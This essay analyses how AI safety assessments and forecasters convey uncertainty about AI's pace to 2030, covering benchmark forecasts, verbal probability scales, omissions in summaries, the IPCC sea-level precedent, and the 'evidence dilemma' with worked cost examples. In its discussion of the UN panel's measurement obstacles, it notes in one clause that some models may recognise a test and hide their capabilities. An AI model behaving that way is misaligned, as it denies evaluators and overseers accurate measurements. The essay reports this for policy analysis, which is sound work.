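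The errors make the longer forecast harder to score fairly. Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will commission a test on the April 2025 version. A score of 75% on that version may be impossible for any system that does the mathematics correctly, so the experts could appear to have overestimated progress to 2030 only because the answer key was wrong.

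Here too, the median is more informative when reported with the spread. For the end of 2027, the middle half of the experts gave best guesses between 41% and 70%. The median expert's own low and high estimates were 38% and 70%, a range about as wide as the spread between experts. For the end of 2025, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed 41.3%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to the figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That was well above the median forecast of 31% but within the typical expert's range.

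The panel also collected the forecasters' reasons, so readers can see which arguments have held up. An official couldn't learn this from "experts forecast 55%" alone. Some forecasters who gave low numbers thought the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it takes a creativity that doesn't come from patterns in text. Forecasters who gave high numbers often pointed to reasoning models, which were new at the time and had room to improve. So far, the high forecasts have been more accurate on this benchmark.

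### How the forecasters have done elsewhere

Experts have underestimated progress on other tests too. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) concludes that recent results suggest its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but systems have reached 33%. The UN panel adds that AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted.

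The respondents whose predictions for 2025 Epoch AI reviewed did better. Their median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They may have done better on FrontierMath partly because they started from a higher score. Epoch AI gives 24% as the score after OpenAI's o3 model came out, while Murphy and colleagues showed their panel a best score of 19%.

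The experts' record is a good reason to doubt a low forecast for next year's test scores, but it is much weaker evidence about a threefold acceleration before 2029. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while effective compute grows at its usual pace, especially when companies work hard on mathematics and programming. Adjusting the pilot's 8% and 20% upwards would be reasonable if forecasters underestimate acceleration for the same reason that they underestimated benchmark scores, such as a general reluctance to extrapolate steep trends.

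### What "plausible" means in numbers

Most statements about pace in the assessments have no number attached. The Safety Report uses "plausible" for every trajectory from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, and its conclusion about energy bottlenecks depends on the word "likely", but its summary and its section on 2030 define neither word numerically. The UN panel's summary also uses "may" and "likely" without numbers.

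Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* how people can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951, his colleagues wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

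Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%, but he let "possible" cover everything between impossibility and certainty. "Plausible" in the AI assessments seems to mean much the same as Kent's "possible", although it sounds more encouraging.

The IPCC took "likely" and "very unlikely" for climate sensitivity from a scale of this kind, which Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in their 2010 *Guidance Note* for the panel. The scale also defines "very likely" as at least 90% and "unlikely" as at most 33%. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 75%, while the IPCC uses it for anything from 66% up. A Whitehall official used to intelligence reports could therefore read "likely" in a scientific assessment as a weaker claim than the scientists intended.

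The table applies these scales to the pilot survey's two medians.

| Source of the wording | Superforecasters' 8% | Experts' 20% |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC scale | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Kent's scale | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| British intelligence scale | Between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" | Highly unlikely |
| METR | "Plausible but unlikely" | "Plausible but unlikely" |
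| Bengio and colleagues, on dramatic acceleration by 2030 | "Plausible" | "Plausible" |

The Safety Report's "dramatic" acceleration is vaguer than the pilot's threefold acceleration, so the last row is only an approximate match. Still, "plausible" and "very unlikely" can describe the same probability while leading readers toward opposite conclusions. In 1999, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that people told there was "some possibility" that a treatment would help were much more willing to recommend it than people told its success was "quite uncertain", though both groups took the phrases to mean similar probabilities.

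Even when a report publishes a scale defining its terms, readers may ignore it. Budescu and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that the authors had in mind. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the definitions. If officials read the same way, a table of definitions at the front of an AI assessment would help them less than ranges printed in the text, such as "unlikely (8% to 20%)".

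The IPCC also has a scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which is separate from its scale for how likely an event is. The confidence rating depends on how much good evidence there is for a finding and how far the evidence and the experts agree. A 20% chance based on a century of flood records and a 20% chance based on eight people's opinions have the same likelihood, but should have very different confidence ratings.

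Bengio and colleagues already give the grounds for such a rating, since they report little consensus among experts and little understanding of the feedback from AI research automation. In IPCC terms, that is low agreement and limited evidence, which means low confidence. They could have written that a threefold acceleration before 2029 is unlikely (medians of 8% and 20% in a pilot survey of 18 forecasters), with low confidence. This is hardly longer than the current passage, and readers would learn both how likely the forecasters thought the acceleration was and how little to rely on their estimates.

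### Whether policymakers should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to a related use of probabilities in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a probability can rest on past frequencies (as with car accidents), on a well-tested theory (as with the paths of asteroids) or on somebody's judgement. Nobody has past cases of AI causing human extinction or an accepted theory of how it would happen, so estimates of that risk rest on judgement alone. In their view, a government that bases policy on such estimates treats guesses as measurements.

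One reply is Schneider's point about climate change, that policymakers who are given no probabilities have to guess them. The writer Scott Alexander had made another case for such numbers earlier that year, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that they convey a person's degree of belief more clearly than words do, and that some forecasters have good records of predicting one-off events for which no frequencies exist.

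Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the argument from track records by saying that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events. A forecaster who says 1% whenever the true chance is one in 10,000 will rarely be proved wrong, because the event almost never happens either way. This is a strong argument against treating estimates of extinction like weather forecasts. It does not show that a government should ignore the risk, and they did not claim that it did.

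Their argument applies much less to the pace of AI. They considered forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results, more achievable and more meaningful because forecasters can build up a record on them. Narayanan also co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper, which consists largely of numerical forecasts about AI. Benchmark scores have a history, and many forecasts can be checked within a year or two. The results have already revealed a bias that nobody could have detected in statements about what is "plausible".

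The threefold acceleration is a harder case. It has a deadline, but there is no past example to learn from, and the measure depends on a hypothetical panel of experts judging which models have equal economic value. If no such acceleration happens before 2029, the outcome will also barely distinguish the two groups' forecasts. The superforecasters gave that result a 92% chance and the experts gave it 80%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15. If the acceleration does happen, it will favour the experts by a factor of 2.5, but that evidence will come too late to help the government prepare.

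A ministry that wants to know which group to trust would learn more from many smaller forecasts. Every six months, it could ask both groups to forecast the time horizon, the cost of matching last year's best model, and how much faster research teams work when AI systems run their experiments. It could then publish each group's track record next to its latest forecast of acceleration.

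## How summaries and agreed wording leave disagreement out

An official with half an hour will read an assessment's summary, and a minister may see only a paragraph that someone else wrote about the summary. A carefully reported forecast is of little use to either of them if it appears only in the full report. Everyone who passes the text on has to shorten it, and conditions, probabilities and reasons for disagreement are easy to cut because the sentences around them still make sense.

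### Four scenarios become three outcomes

Bengio and colleagues spend the 12 pages of section 1.3 of the 2026 Safety Report on what AI may be able to do by 2030. They write that experts disagree, with little consensus on which trajectory is most likely. They reprint the OECD's four scenarios and quote the 8% and 20% forecasts of a sharp acceleration. In his foreword, Bengio presents the scenarios and forecasts as a new feature that should help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

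Neither appears in the executive summary, which covers the subject in four sentences. The last calls it "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the same three outcomes on its web page about the report, but replaces "it is plausible that progress could" with "AI could".

| | Section 1.3 | Executive summary | Australian page |
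|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by 2030 | Four | Three | Three |
| How likely they are | "Plausible", with "little expert consensus" on the likeliest | "Plausible" | "Could" |
| Causes | Several pages | One example each for slower and faster progress | Missing |
| Disagreement among experts | Present | Missing | Missing |
| Forecasts | 8% and 20%, and 18% on a condition | Missing | Missing |
| Advice | Plan for several scenarios | None in this passage | Adopt risk management practices |

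Readers can easily miss that the disagreement has been left out. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call the trajectory of capability growth "uncertain" and "hard to predict", but don't mention that experts disagree about it. An official who reads this will probably hedge, without thinking to ask the two camps why they disagree. Bengio and colleagues were willing to report disputes in the summary, since they write there that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs and give each side's view.

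The summary has three outcomes because Bengio and colleagues merged the scenario in which progress stalls with the one in which it slows. Those two scenarios would be very different for a government. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 will be much like today's, but if it only slows, they will still become noticeably more useful. Because of the merger, a reader who gives every listed outcome the same weight would also put the chance of acceleration at 33% instead of 25%, and the chance of a slowdown or stall at 33% instead of 50%.

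Other summaries vary. The law firm Wiggin quotes the "plausible" sentence in full, including the causes it gives. The civil-society project CADE writes in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* that progress "could slow, plateau, or accelerate". This leaves out the possibility that progress continues at its current rate, which many readers would think most likely.

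The Australian page is a short notice with a link to the full report, so it can't fairly be expected to include forecasts. But the department does add its own conclusion, that the uncertainty highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios. Those plans would have to include a stall in capability growth, in which a government might have paid for data centres that nobody needs. Better risk management by AI developers would not address that problem.

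### Leanings that nobody labels as estimates

The executive summary gives no probabilities, but it leans towards further progress. Bengio and colleagues write that the trajectory is uncertain "but current trends are consistent with continued improvement". In the introduction, they write that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without a reference or a number. At the start of the first chapter, they write that sustained investment "is expected to drive continued capability progress through 2030", without saying who expects it.

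"Consistent with" is a weak phrase, since evidence is consistent with any prediction it doesn't contradict. People would have seen rapid growth up to 2025 whether progress was going to continue until 2030 or stop in 2027. The speed of passenger aircraft, one of the historical comparisons in section 1.3, climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In 1955, the trend was consistent with continued improvement, and it would have misled anyone who took that as a forecast. Readers will probably take the phrase as a mild prediction anyway, because there would be little reason to include it otherwise.

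The sentence about "most experts" is stronger, but it covers whether capabilities will improve, not how fast. People who expect progress to slow and people who expect an explosion both expect improvement, so the sentence doesn't conflict with the "little expert consensus" of section 1.3. Together, the two passages mean that most experts don't expect a complete stall, and that there is little agreement on how fast progress will be. This is more informative than anything in the executive summary, but readers have to work it out from passages 18 pages apart. The summary also merges "slow" with "plateau", although most experts apparently don't expect a plateau and many of them might expect progress to slow.

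Bengio and colleagues, the chair and lead writers, were more direct in their article about the Key Updates. They wrote that recent gains suggest AI capabilities are "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". This is a rough estimate of which outcome is more likely, so a critic could challenge it in a way that nobody can challenge "consistent with".

### The UN panel's list of trajectories

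The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, so its Preliminary Report should be a better place to find disagreement. The panel opens Section 3.1, on the science of AI and its future, with a "main takeaway" that the field is advancing rapidly towards networks of AI agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems".

Two pages later, the panel gives a list headed "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". For the short term, the panel lists larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks. For the medium term, it lists models capable of causal reasoning and the integration of AI with robotics. For the long term, it lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology".

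The list's heading refers to several trajectories, but the entries are three stages of a single one. None of the stages has a probability, a reference or a date, so "long-term" could mean 2032 or 2060. The panel mentions no expert who doubts that the later stages will arrive. The heading includes the word "possible" but the takeaway doesn't, so someone who reads only the takeaway gets a firmer claim than the list supports.

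"Exponential acceleration" is also ambiguous. The panel could mean that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate, which people who hold the gradual view could accept, or that the doublings will come faster and faster, which is the fast view.

The list does include one argument for slower progress. The panel writes, with a reference, that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. But it doesn't discuss whether the shortage could prevent the later stages, which an official would want to know.

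Other parts of the report don't fill this gap. In section 2.6, the UN panel notes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It writes that this creates a feedback loop which "some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances", but doesn't say what other forecasters expect. The panel also cites the test of AI research engineering that Bengio and colleagues use. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test omits real-world bottlenecks, while the panel describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because systems have improved since. Both comments are reasonable, but each document includes only one of them.

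In sections 3.4 and 3.7, on risks and governance, the panel writes that the pace of development already exceeds society's capacity to manage the risks, and that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. In section 4, it lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the environment. The future pace of AI capabilities is not among them, though the panel calls the seven "example areas" and may not have meant the list to be complete.

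The panel reports disagreement on other subjects. It gives figures for the disagreement among economists, and in section 3.5 it notes that some experts attribute recent election incidents to AI-enabled interference while others contest this. But it never states in the main text that experts disagree about how fast capabilities will grow.

A footnote may even suggest that experts agree about AI progress. The panel concludes from its survey of economists and other experts that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". But this result concerns economic forecasts, and the same experts could still disagree widely about how likely fast progress is.

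The panel wrote that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". On the day the report came out, the UN's own news service dropped that condition in *‘The science is here’*, which said the agents "will soon complete" such tasks. Experts disagree about whether the rate will continue, so leaving out the condition also left out their disagreement.

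### The sea-level range of 2007

Climate scientists faced a similar problem when the IPCC projected sea-level rise in its 2007 summary for policymakers. Compared with 1980–1999, seas were projected to be 0.18 to 0.38 metres higher by the 2090s in the scenario with the least warming, and the highest figure in any scenario was 0.59 metres. According to the table's heading, these model-based ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Some glaciers in Greenland and ice streams in West Antarctica had recently sped up, and scientists did not know whether this would continue.

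Many readers missed the heading. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, complained that some newspapers had reported a cut in the IPCC's sea-level projection from 88 centimetres to 59, and others a cut from 88 to 43. The 88 centimetres came from the previous assessment, in 2001. Its range wasn't comparable with the new one, which left out part of the rise that ice might cause. The two ranges also covered slightly different periods, as GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* shows.

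The range partly accounted for ice flow. The IPCC (2007) assumed that the recent acceleration would keep adding water at the same rate. It also calculated that the rise would be 0.02 metres lower if the acceleration were a short-term adjustment that faded over about a century. If ice flow instead increased in proportion to global temperature, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper bound, raising it to between 0.69 and 0.79 metres.

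The assumption in the table is much closer to the low alternative than to the high one, though it looks like a neutral middle course. A reader who saw only the table could not have known that the possible error was five to ten times as large on the high side as on the low side.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which numerical estimates then anchor in policymakers' minds. Because the basic science of climate change was by then widely accepted, they thought governments needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another show of agreement. In particular, they thought policymakers had to understand the extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay". Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, so the criticism came partly from inside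 the organization.

Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* also raises a broader worry about premature consensus, in which experts settle on a shared method before they understand the process it describes. Its example is the cost of cutting emissions. Most estimates came from models that left out "endogenous technical change", meaning technology that improves in response to policy and investment. If all the models leave out the same thing, their agreement is not evidence that it doesn't matter. The AI assessments could make a similar mistake, since both the Safety Report and the UN report rely on the same time-horizon research for their main trend in what AI agents can do.

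The IPCC argued in its defence that an assessment should not quantify what it cannot support. Its summary stated that "larger values cannot be excluded", but that the effects were too poorly understood to assess their likelihood or to give a best estimate or an upper bound. A January 2008 letter in *Science* (listed by India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008) called several of the critics' statements misleading and rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

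The defence of the IPCC's honesty is convincing. *Clarity on uncertainty*, a commentary on the dispute, says the IPCC leaves such possibilities to caveats in the full report, but Grist notes that this caveat was also in the summary. The IPCC could not have given a probability without inventing one.

The defence is weaker on presentation. The report deliberately gave no upper bound, but the largest number in its table was 0.59, and people will read that as the upper bound whatever the heading says. GRID-Arendal's chart handles this better by showing the modelled range as a dark bar and extending it with a lighter one for the "poorly quantified" contribution from the ice sheets. Readers can see, without needing a probability, that the sea might rise further and that scientists are less sure about that part.

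By 2013, the IPCC knew enough to include rapid changes in ice flow, and its highest figure for sea-level rise by the end of the century went up from 0.59 metres in 2007 to 0.82 metres. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they used different periods and emissions scenarios, but a government that had planned for 0.59 metres would have had to revise its plans.

### What the procedures can explain

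The IPCC's critics blamed procedure, and the AI assessments also depend on groups agreeing on a text, though little is known about how they did so. The Safety Report's writers, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content, and its executive summary is three pages long. The UN panel wrote its report within three months of its first meeting, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its members claim only a broad consensus. Neither document explains its omissions about the pace of AI, so any explanation is an inference.

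The need to keep summaries short is the most obvious reason they leave disagreement out, but it cannot be the whole reason in the Safety Report. The IPCC had to reduce 11 chapters by 600 authors to a 21-page summary, and IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* reports that the panel sometimes omits hotly debated items to get its main points across. In the Safety Report, however, Bengio and colleagues use 21 words of the passage to describe investment in data centres, more than the 16 needed to say "In a small survey, median estimates of a threefold acceleration before 2029 were 8% and 20%."

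The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, and Bengio is one of the panel's chairs, so its members had access to the four scenarios and the forecasts. Lack of information therefore doesn't explain the panel's omission either. Its members may have run out of time. Another possibility is that a few members drafted section 3.1 and that the economists, with more interest in disagreement, drafted section 3.3.

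The need for wording that everyone accepts could also have an effect. Suppose each member $i$ of a panel gives acceleration a probability $p_i$, and nobody will sign a sentence that contradicts their own estimate. The strongest statement about the probability $P$ that they can all sign is

$$\min_i p_i \le P \le \max_i p_i$$

Adding a member can widen this range but never narrow it. On the split panel from earlier, where five experts say 5% and five say 55%, everyone can sign "between 5% and 55%", which would be expressed in words as something like "plausible". Governments find a larger and more diverse panel more credible, but under this rule its agreed statement will usually be less informative.

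A broad consensus can produce firm sentences that leave out the minority's view, whereas unanimity tends to produce vague ones. On the lopsided panel, nine experts say 25% and one says 75%. If all ten have to agree, the range is 25% to 75%. If one member in ten may decline to endorse a sentence, the panel can write "25%" without telling readers that anyone disagreed. The UN panel's confident list looks more like a firm statement with the minority left out, although nothing published shows that any member objected to it.

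The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) instead attributed the caution about sea level to "scientific reticence", a habit of excessive caution among scientists themselves. If he was right, new procedures would help little, because scientists would soften their views before any meeting began. The AI assessments offer some evidence against this. A forecast of self-improving agents is clearly not reticent, and Bengio and his lead writers were blunter in a magazine article than in the Safety Report, which suggests that the format had an effect.

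The Safety Report's summary includes dramatic acceleration, and the UN panel's list ends with it, so the criticism that consensus plays down extremes doesn't fit the AI documents either. Both passages leave out how much the experts disagree about dramatic acceleration.

One easy improvement would be to copy the IPCC's 2007 summary, which ends each substantive paragraph with curly-bracketed references to the chapter sections that support it. Bengio and colleagues give no such reference in their passage on progress to 2030. If the passage ended with "{1.3}", an official unsure how likely "plausible" meant would at least know which section to check.

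A panel can also agree on a description of its own disagreement. The ten members of the split panel will never all accept one probability of acceleration, but they can all sign the sentence "Five of us put it at about 5% and five at about 55%", because it is true whichever half is right. This sentence would describe only the panel, not the whole field, and members would have to be willing to state a number. That seems a reasonable request of a body whose mandate includes documenting disagreements.

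## The "evidence dilemma" of acting before evidence arrives

The summaries do keep one idea about uncertainty. Near the front, the Safety Report and the UN report both warn policymakers of an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early on AI risks has to rely on weak evidence, and one that waits for better evidence may act too late. While the other techniques describe what experts expect, this one describes what a government could lose by moving too soon or too late. To use it, a minister would still largely have to decide which experts are right about pace.

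### Three versions of the dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives the fullest version of the dilemma, which it traces to the "pace and unpredictability" of AI progress. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if capabilities leap suddenly.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues still warned against acting too early and waiting too long, but they changed the wording of both warnings. Acting too early can now lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting for "conclusive data" can leave society vulnerable. They dropped the word "unnecessary", which was the plainest acknowledgement that a risk may never materialise. They also added "entrenching", which makes early action look riskier, since a useless rule does much less damage if a government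 can repeal it the next year. "Conclusive data" is a higher bar than the "stronger evidence" of 2025. Few people advise governments to wait for it, so the new wording also makes waiting look less reasonable than it often is.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names only one of the two risks, that of waiting too long. It writes that policymakers need evidence for their decisions, "but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make ...". A reader can infer that decisions made without evidence may be bad, but the definition doesn't mention rules that are useless or hard to remove. An official who saw only this version could easily conclude that acting earlier is always safer.

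| | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society unprepared, or the risk impossible to reduce | Early warning systems, measures with triggers, proof of safety before release |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Ineffective measures become entrenched | Society vulnerable to potentially serious harm | A summary of what researchers know and where the gaps are |
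| UN report, 2026 | Missing | Too late to decide | Better tests, study of models' inner workings, monitoring after release |

The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" in its main text, at the end of a section that lists six obstacles to measuring AI. For example, developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and some models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. The panel then describes the three responses in the last row of the table and names a difficulty with each. Realistic tests are expensive, and few organisations have paid for them. Outsiders need deeper access to closed models to study their inner workings. Once people download an open model, its developer can no longer see how they use it.

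These responses are good reasons to expect better evidence, but they don't show that it will arrive in time, and the panel's definition of the dilemma is about timing. A minister who reads "not insurmountable" might reasonably ask when the evidence will be available.

### The premises

The argument behind all three versions has roughly these premises:

1. AI capabilities grow faster than evidence about their risks.
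2. Rules based on weak evidence may be bad ones, and governments find them hard to remove.
3. Waiting can expose people to serious harm that an earlier rule would have prevented.

If all three are true, neither acting nor waiting is safe.

The 2025 edition itself illustrates premise 1. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio admits he had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note about the results. Evidence of what o3 could do had come within weeks, but he had none about its real-world effects and could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

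However, one surprise doesn't establish premise 1, which is about relative speed in the future. If progress stalled in 2027, researchers would have years to study systems much like the ones they already had, and the evidence would catch up.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples that support premise 2. They argue that regulation tends to fix categories too early. For instance, a law might classify all AI in insurance as high-risk, even though insurers use it both to decide claims and to read the text on scanned forms. The premise also depends on such rules being hard to remove, because a bad rule that expires after two years does limited harm.

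Premise 3 fails if small harms come first and a government can respond to them before the large ones arrive. Whether it can depends on how quickly the large harms follow the small ones, and therefore on the pace of capability growth.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

The evidence dilemma resembles an older one that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

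The 2026 Safety Report describes rules becoming entrenched, whereas Collingridge was concerned with the technology itself becoming entrenched. His dilemma also doesn't require fast progress. Cars took decades to reshape cities, and planners still found the result very hard to undo. Someone who holds the gradual view can therefore accept Collingridge's dilemma for AI but reject the evidence dilemma, because they expect researchers to have time to study each generation of systems. The UN panel's version is the closest to Collingridge's, since both are about control that comes too late, but the panel blames the speed of AI development, while he blamed people's growing dependence on the technology.

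Unlike the evidence dilemma, the precautionary principle is a rule for how to act. In the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. In 2025, Bengio mentioned such a requirement as one of several ways to ease the evidence dilemma, but the dilemma doesn't imply it. A government could accept every premise above and still wait if it thought bad rules would be very harmful.

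The UN panel's definition leaves out the drawbacks of acting early, which makes it hard to distinguish from an argument for precaution. This is awkward because the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule would cost $C = 10$ billion pounds if a government adopted it now, and would prevent a loss of $L = 100$ billion pounds if AI progress is fast. These numbers are invented. Let $p$ be the probability of fast progress, and let $q$ be the probability, given fast progress, that a warning arrives in time for the government to adopt the rule before the loss.

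Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. If the government waits and progress is slow, it pays nothing. If progress is fast, it pays 10 when the warning comes in time and loses 100 when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

$$p\,[(1-q)L + qC]$$

The table gives this cost for several values of $p$ and $q$. Waiting is the cheaper choice wherever the figure is below 10.

| Chance that a warning comes in time | Fast progress 8% likely | Fast progress 20% likely | Fast progress 50% likely |
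|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 3.7 | 9.2 | 23.0 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 14.6 | 36.5 |

If fast progress has a 20% chance, the government should wait when warnings are reliable and act when they are not. If warnings have only a 30% chance of arriving in time, it should act once $p$ passes 13.7%. In METR's pilot survey, superforecasters gave a sharp acceleration an 8% chance and experts gave it 20%, so in this example the two groups would give the government opposite advice. At 8%, waiting has the lower expected loss even if no warning ever comes, because 8% of 100 is less than 10.

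The pace of progress affects $q$ as well as $p$. Suppose the first clear warning comes when the time horizon is four doublings short of a dangerous level, and the government needs 18 months to turn a warning into a rule. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the government has 28 months and acts in time. If it doubles every four months, the government has 16 months and acts two months too late. Two experts could agree that fast progress has a 20% chance and still disagree about whether to wait, because they mean different speeds by "fast". A minister therefore needs an estimate of how fast progress would be, as well as the probability that it accelerates.

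The example depends on several assumptions:

- the rule prevents the whole loss, whether the government adopts it now or later
- it costs the same now or later
- slow progress does no damage that the rule would have prevented
- there are no false alarms
- the government cares only about the average cost, and has no other options while it waits

Changing the first assumption can reverse the answer. If a rule written now, on weak evidence, had only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, acting now would cost 10 for the rule plus an expected loss of 10, or 20 in total. Waiting would be better, at 14.6, as long as the later rule worked. The word "ineffective" in both editions of the Safety Report refers to this concern. "Unnecessary" refers to the 80% chance that progress isn't fast and the government has spent 10 for nothing. "Entrenching" refers to how long the government keeps paying for the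 rule.

Many people who hold the gradual view would object to the third assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press without any explosion in capability. If the rule also prevented a loss of 5 under slow progress, the expected loss from waiting at $p = 8\%$ and $q = 30\%$ would rise from 5.8 to 10.4, and the government should act. Someone who doubts that progress will be fast can therefore have good reasons to want early rules.

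### Decisions that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, examines whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will later learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can still choose to develop it once they know. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of the two uses will develop too much, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

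The same reasoning applies to the rule in the example. Suppose its cost of 10 is 2 a year for five years, and that after one year everyone can see whether progress is fast. A permanent rule costs 10. A rule that the government can repeal costs 2 in the first year, and the remaining 8 only if progress is fast. If the probability of fast progress is $p = 20\%$, the repealable rule costs 3.6 on average, so the power to repeal saves 6.4. Acting now would then be slightly better than waiting even if warnings arrived in time in 90% of cases. If warnings are poor, somebody who puts the probability of fast progress at only 8% should also support the rule, because it would cost 2.6 on average and waiting would cost 5.8.

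A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, is the obvious way to keep this option. It works only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse, and by the expiry date some firms will have built their businesses around it.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies, as Bengio notes in the 2025 edition. A government that postpones a decision about open models may therefore lose the chance to make it. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so a policymaker needs to know how hard it would be to undo both the rule and the harm. None of the three definitions addresses whether both can be reversed. The 2025 edition mentions harm that may become impossible to reduce, but not permanent rules. The 2026 edition mentions entrenched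 rules, but describes the harm only as "potentially serious". The UN panel mentions only decisions that come too late.

### What policymakers learn from the dilemma

The framing is useful mainly because it presents waiting as a choice with downsides. A minister who postpones a bill until the evidence is clearer may feel that she has decided nothing, and her critics will often find it easier to blame her for a bad law than for a missing one. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, similarly argues that disputes among experts make it tempting to put off action, although "delay carries its own risks". It also argues that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so governments need to start before the technology arrives. If the minister's government builds nothing while it waits, it will need longer to respond and is therefore more likely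 to be too late.

But the word "dilemma" suggests that the two errors are about equally bad, and neither report compares them. If the loss in the example were 20 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting would be only 3.4 at $p = 20\%$ and $q = 30\%$, which would hardly be a dilemma. If the loss were 1,000, the expected loss from waiting would be about 141. The term "AI risks" covers both small and large losses. A government considering labels for AI-generated images therefore gets the same sentence of advice as one considering safeguards against biological weapons, although they face very different choices.

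The framing also doesn't show who bears the consequences of each error. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that many of the harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, and that poorer countries are especially vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to limit the damage. Suppose the developers' home country would bear 8 of the rule's cost of 10, but only 20 of the loss of 100. At $p = 20\%$ and $q = 30\%$, the expected cost of waiting for that country is 3.3, less than its share of the rule's cost, so it should wait. For the rest of the world, the expected cost of waiting is 11.3 and its share of the rule's cost is only 2, so it would want the rule now. The world as a whole should act, but the only government able to regulate the developers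 would rationally decline.

Most governments can't choose whether to act early or late on the most advanced models. The UN panel says that most countries lack the expertise even to assess these models, and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The panel defines the dilemma as one that "policymakers" face, without distinguishing those in the United States from those in Kenya.

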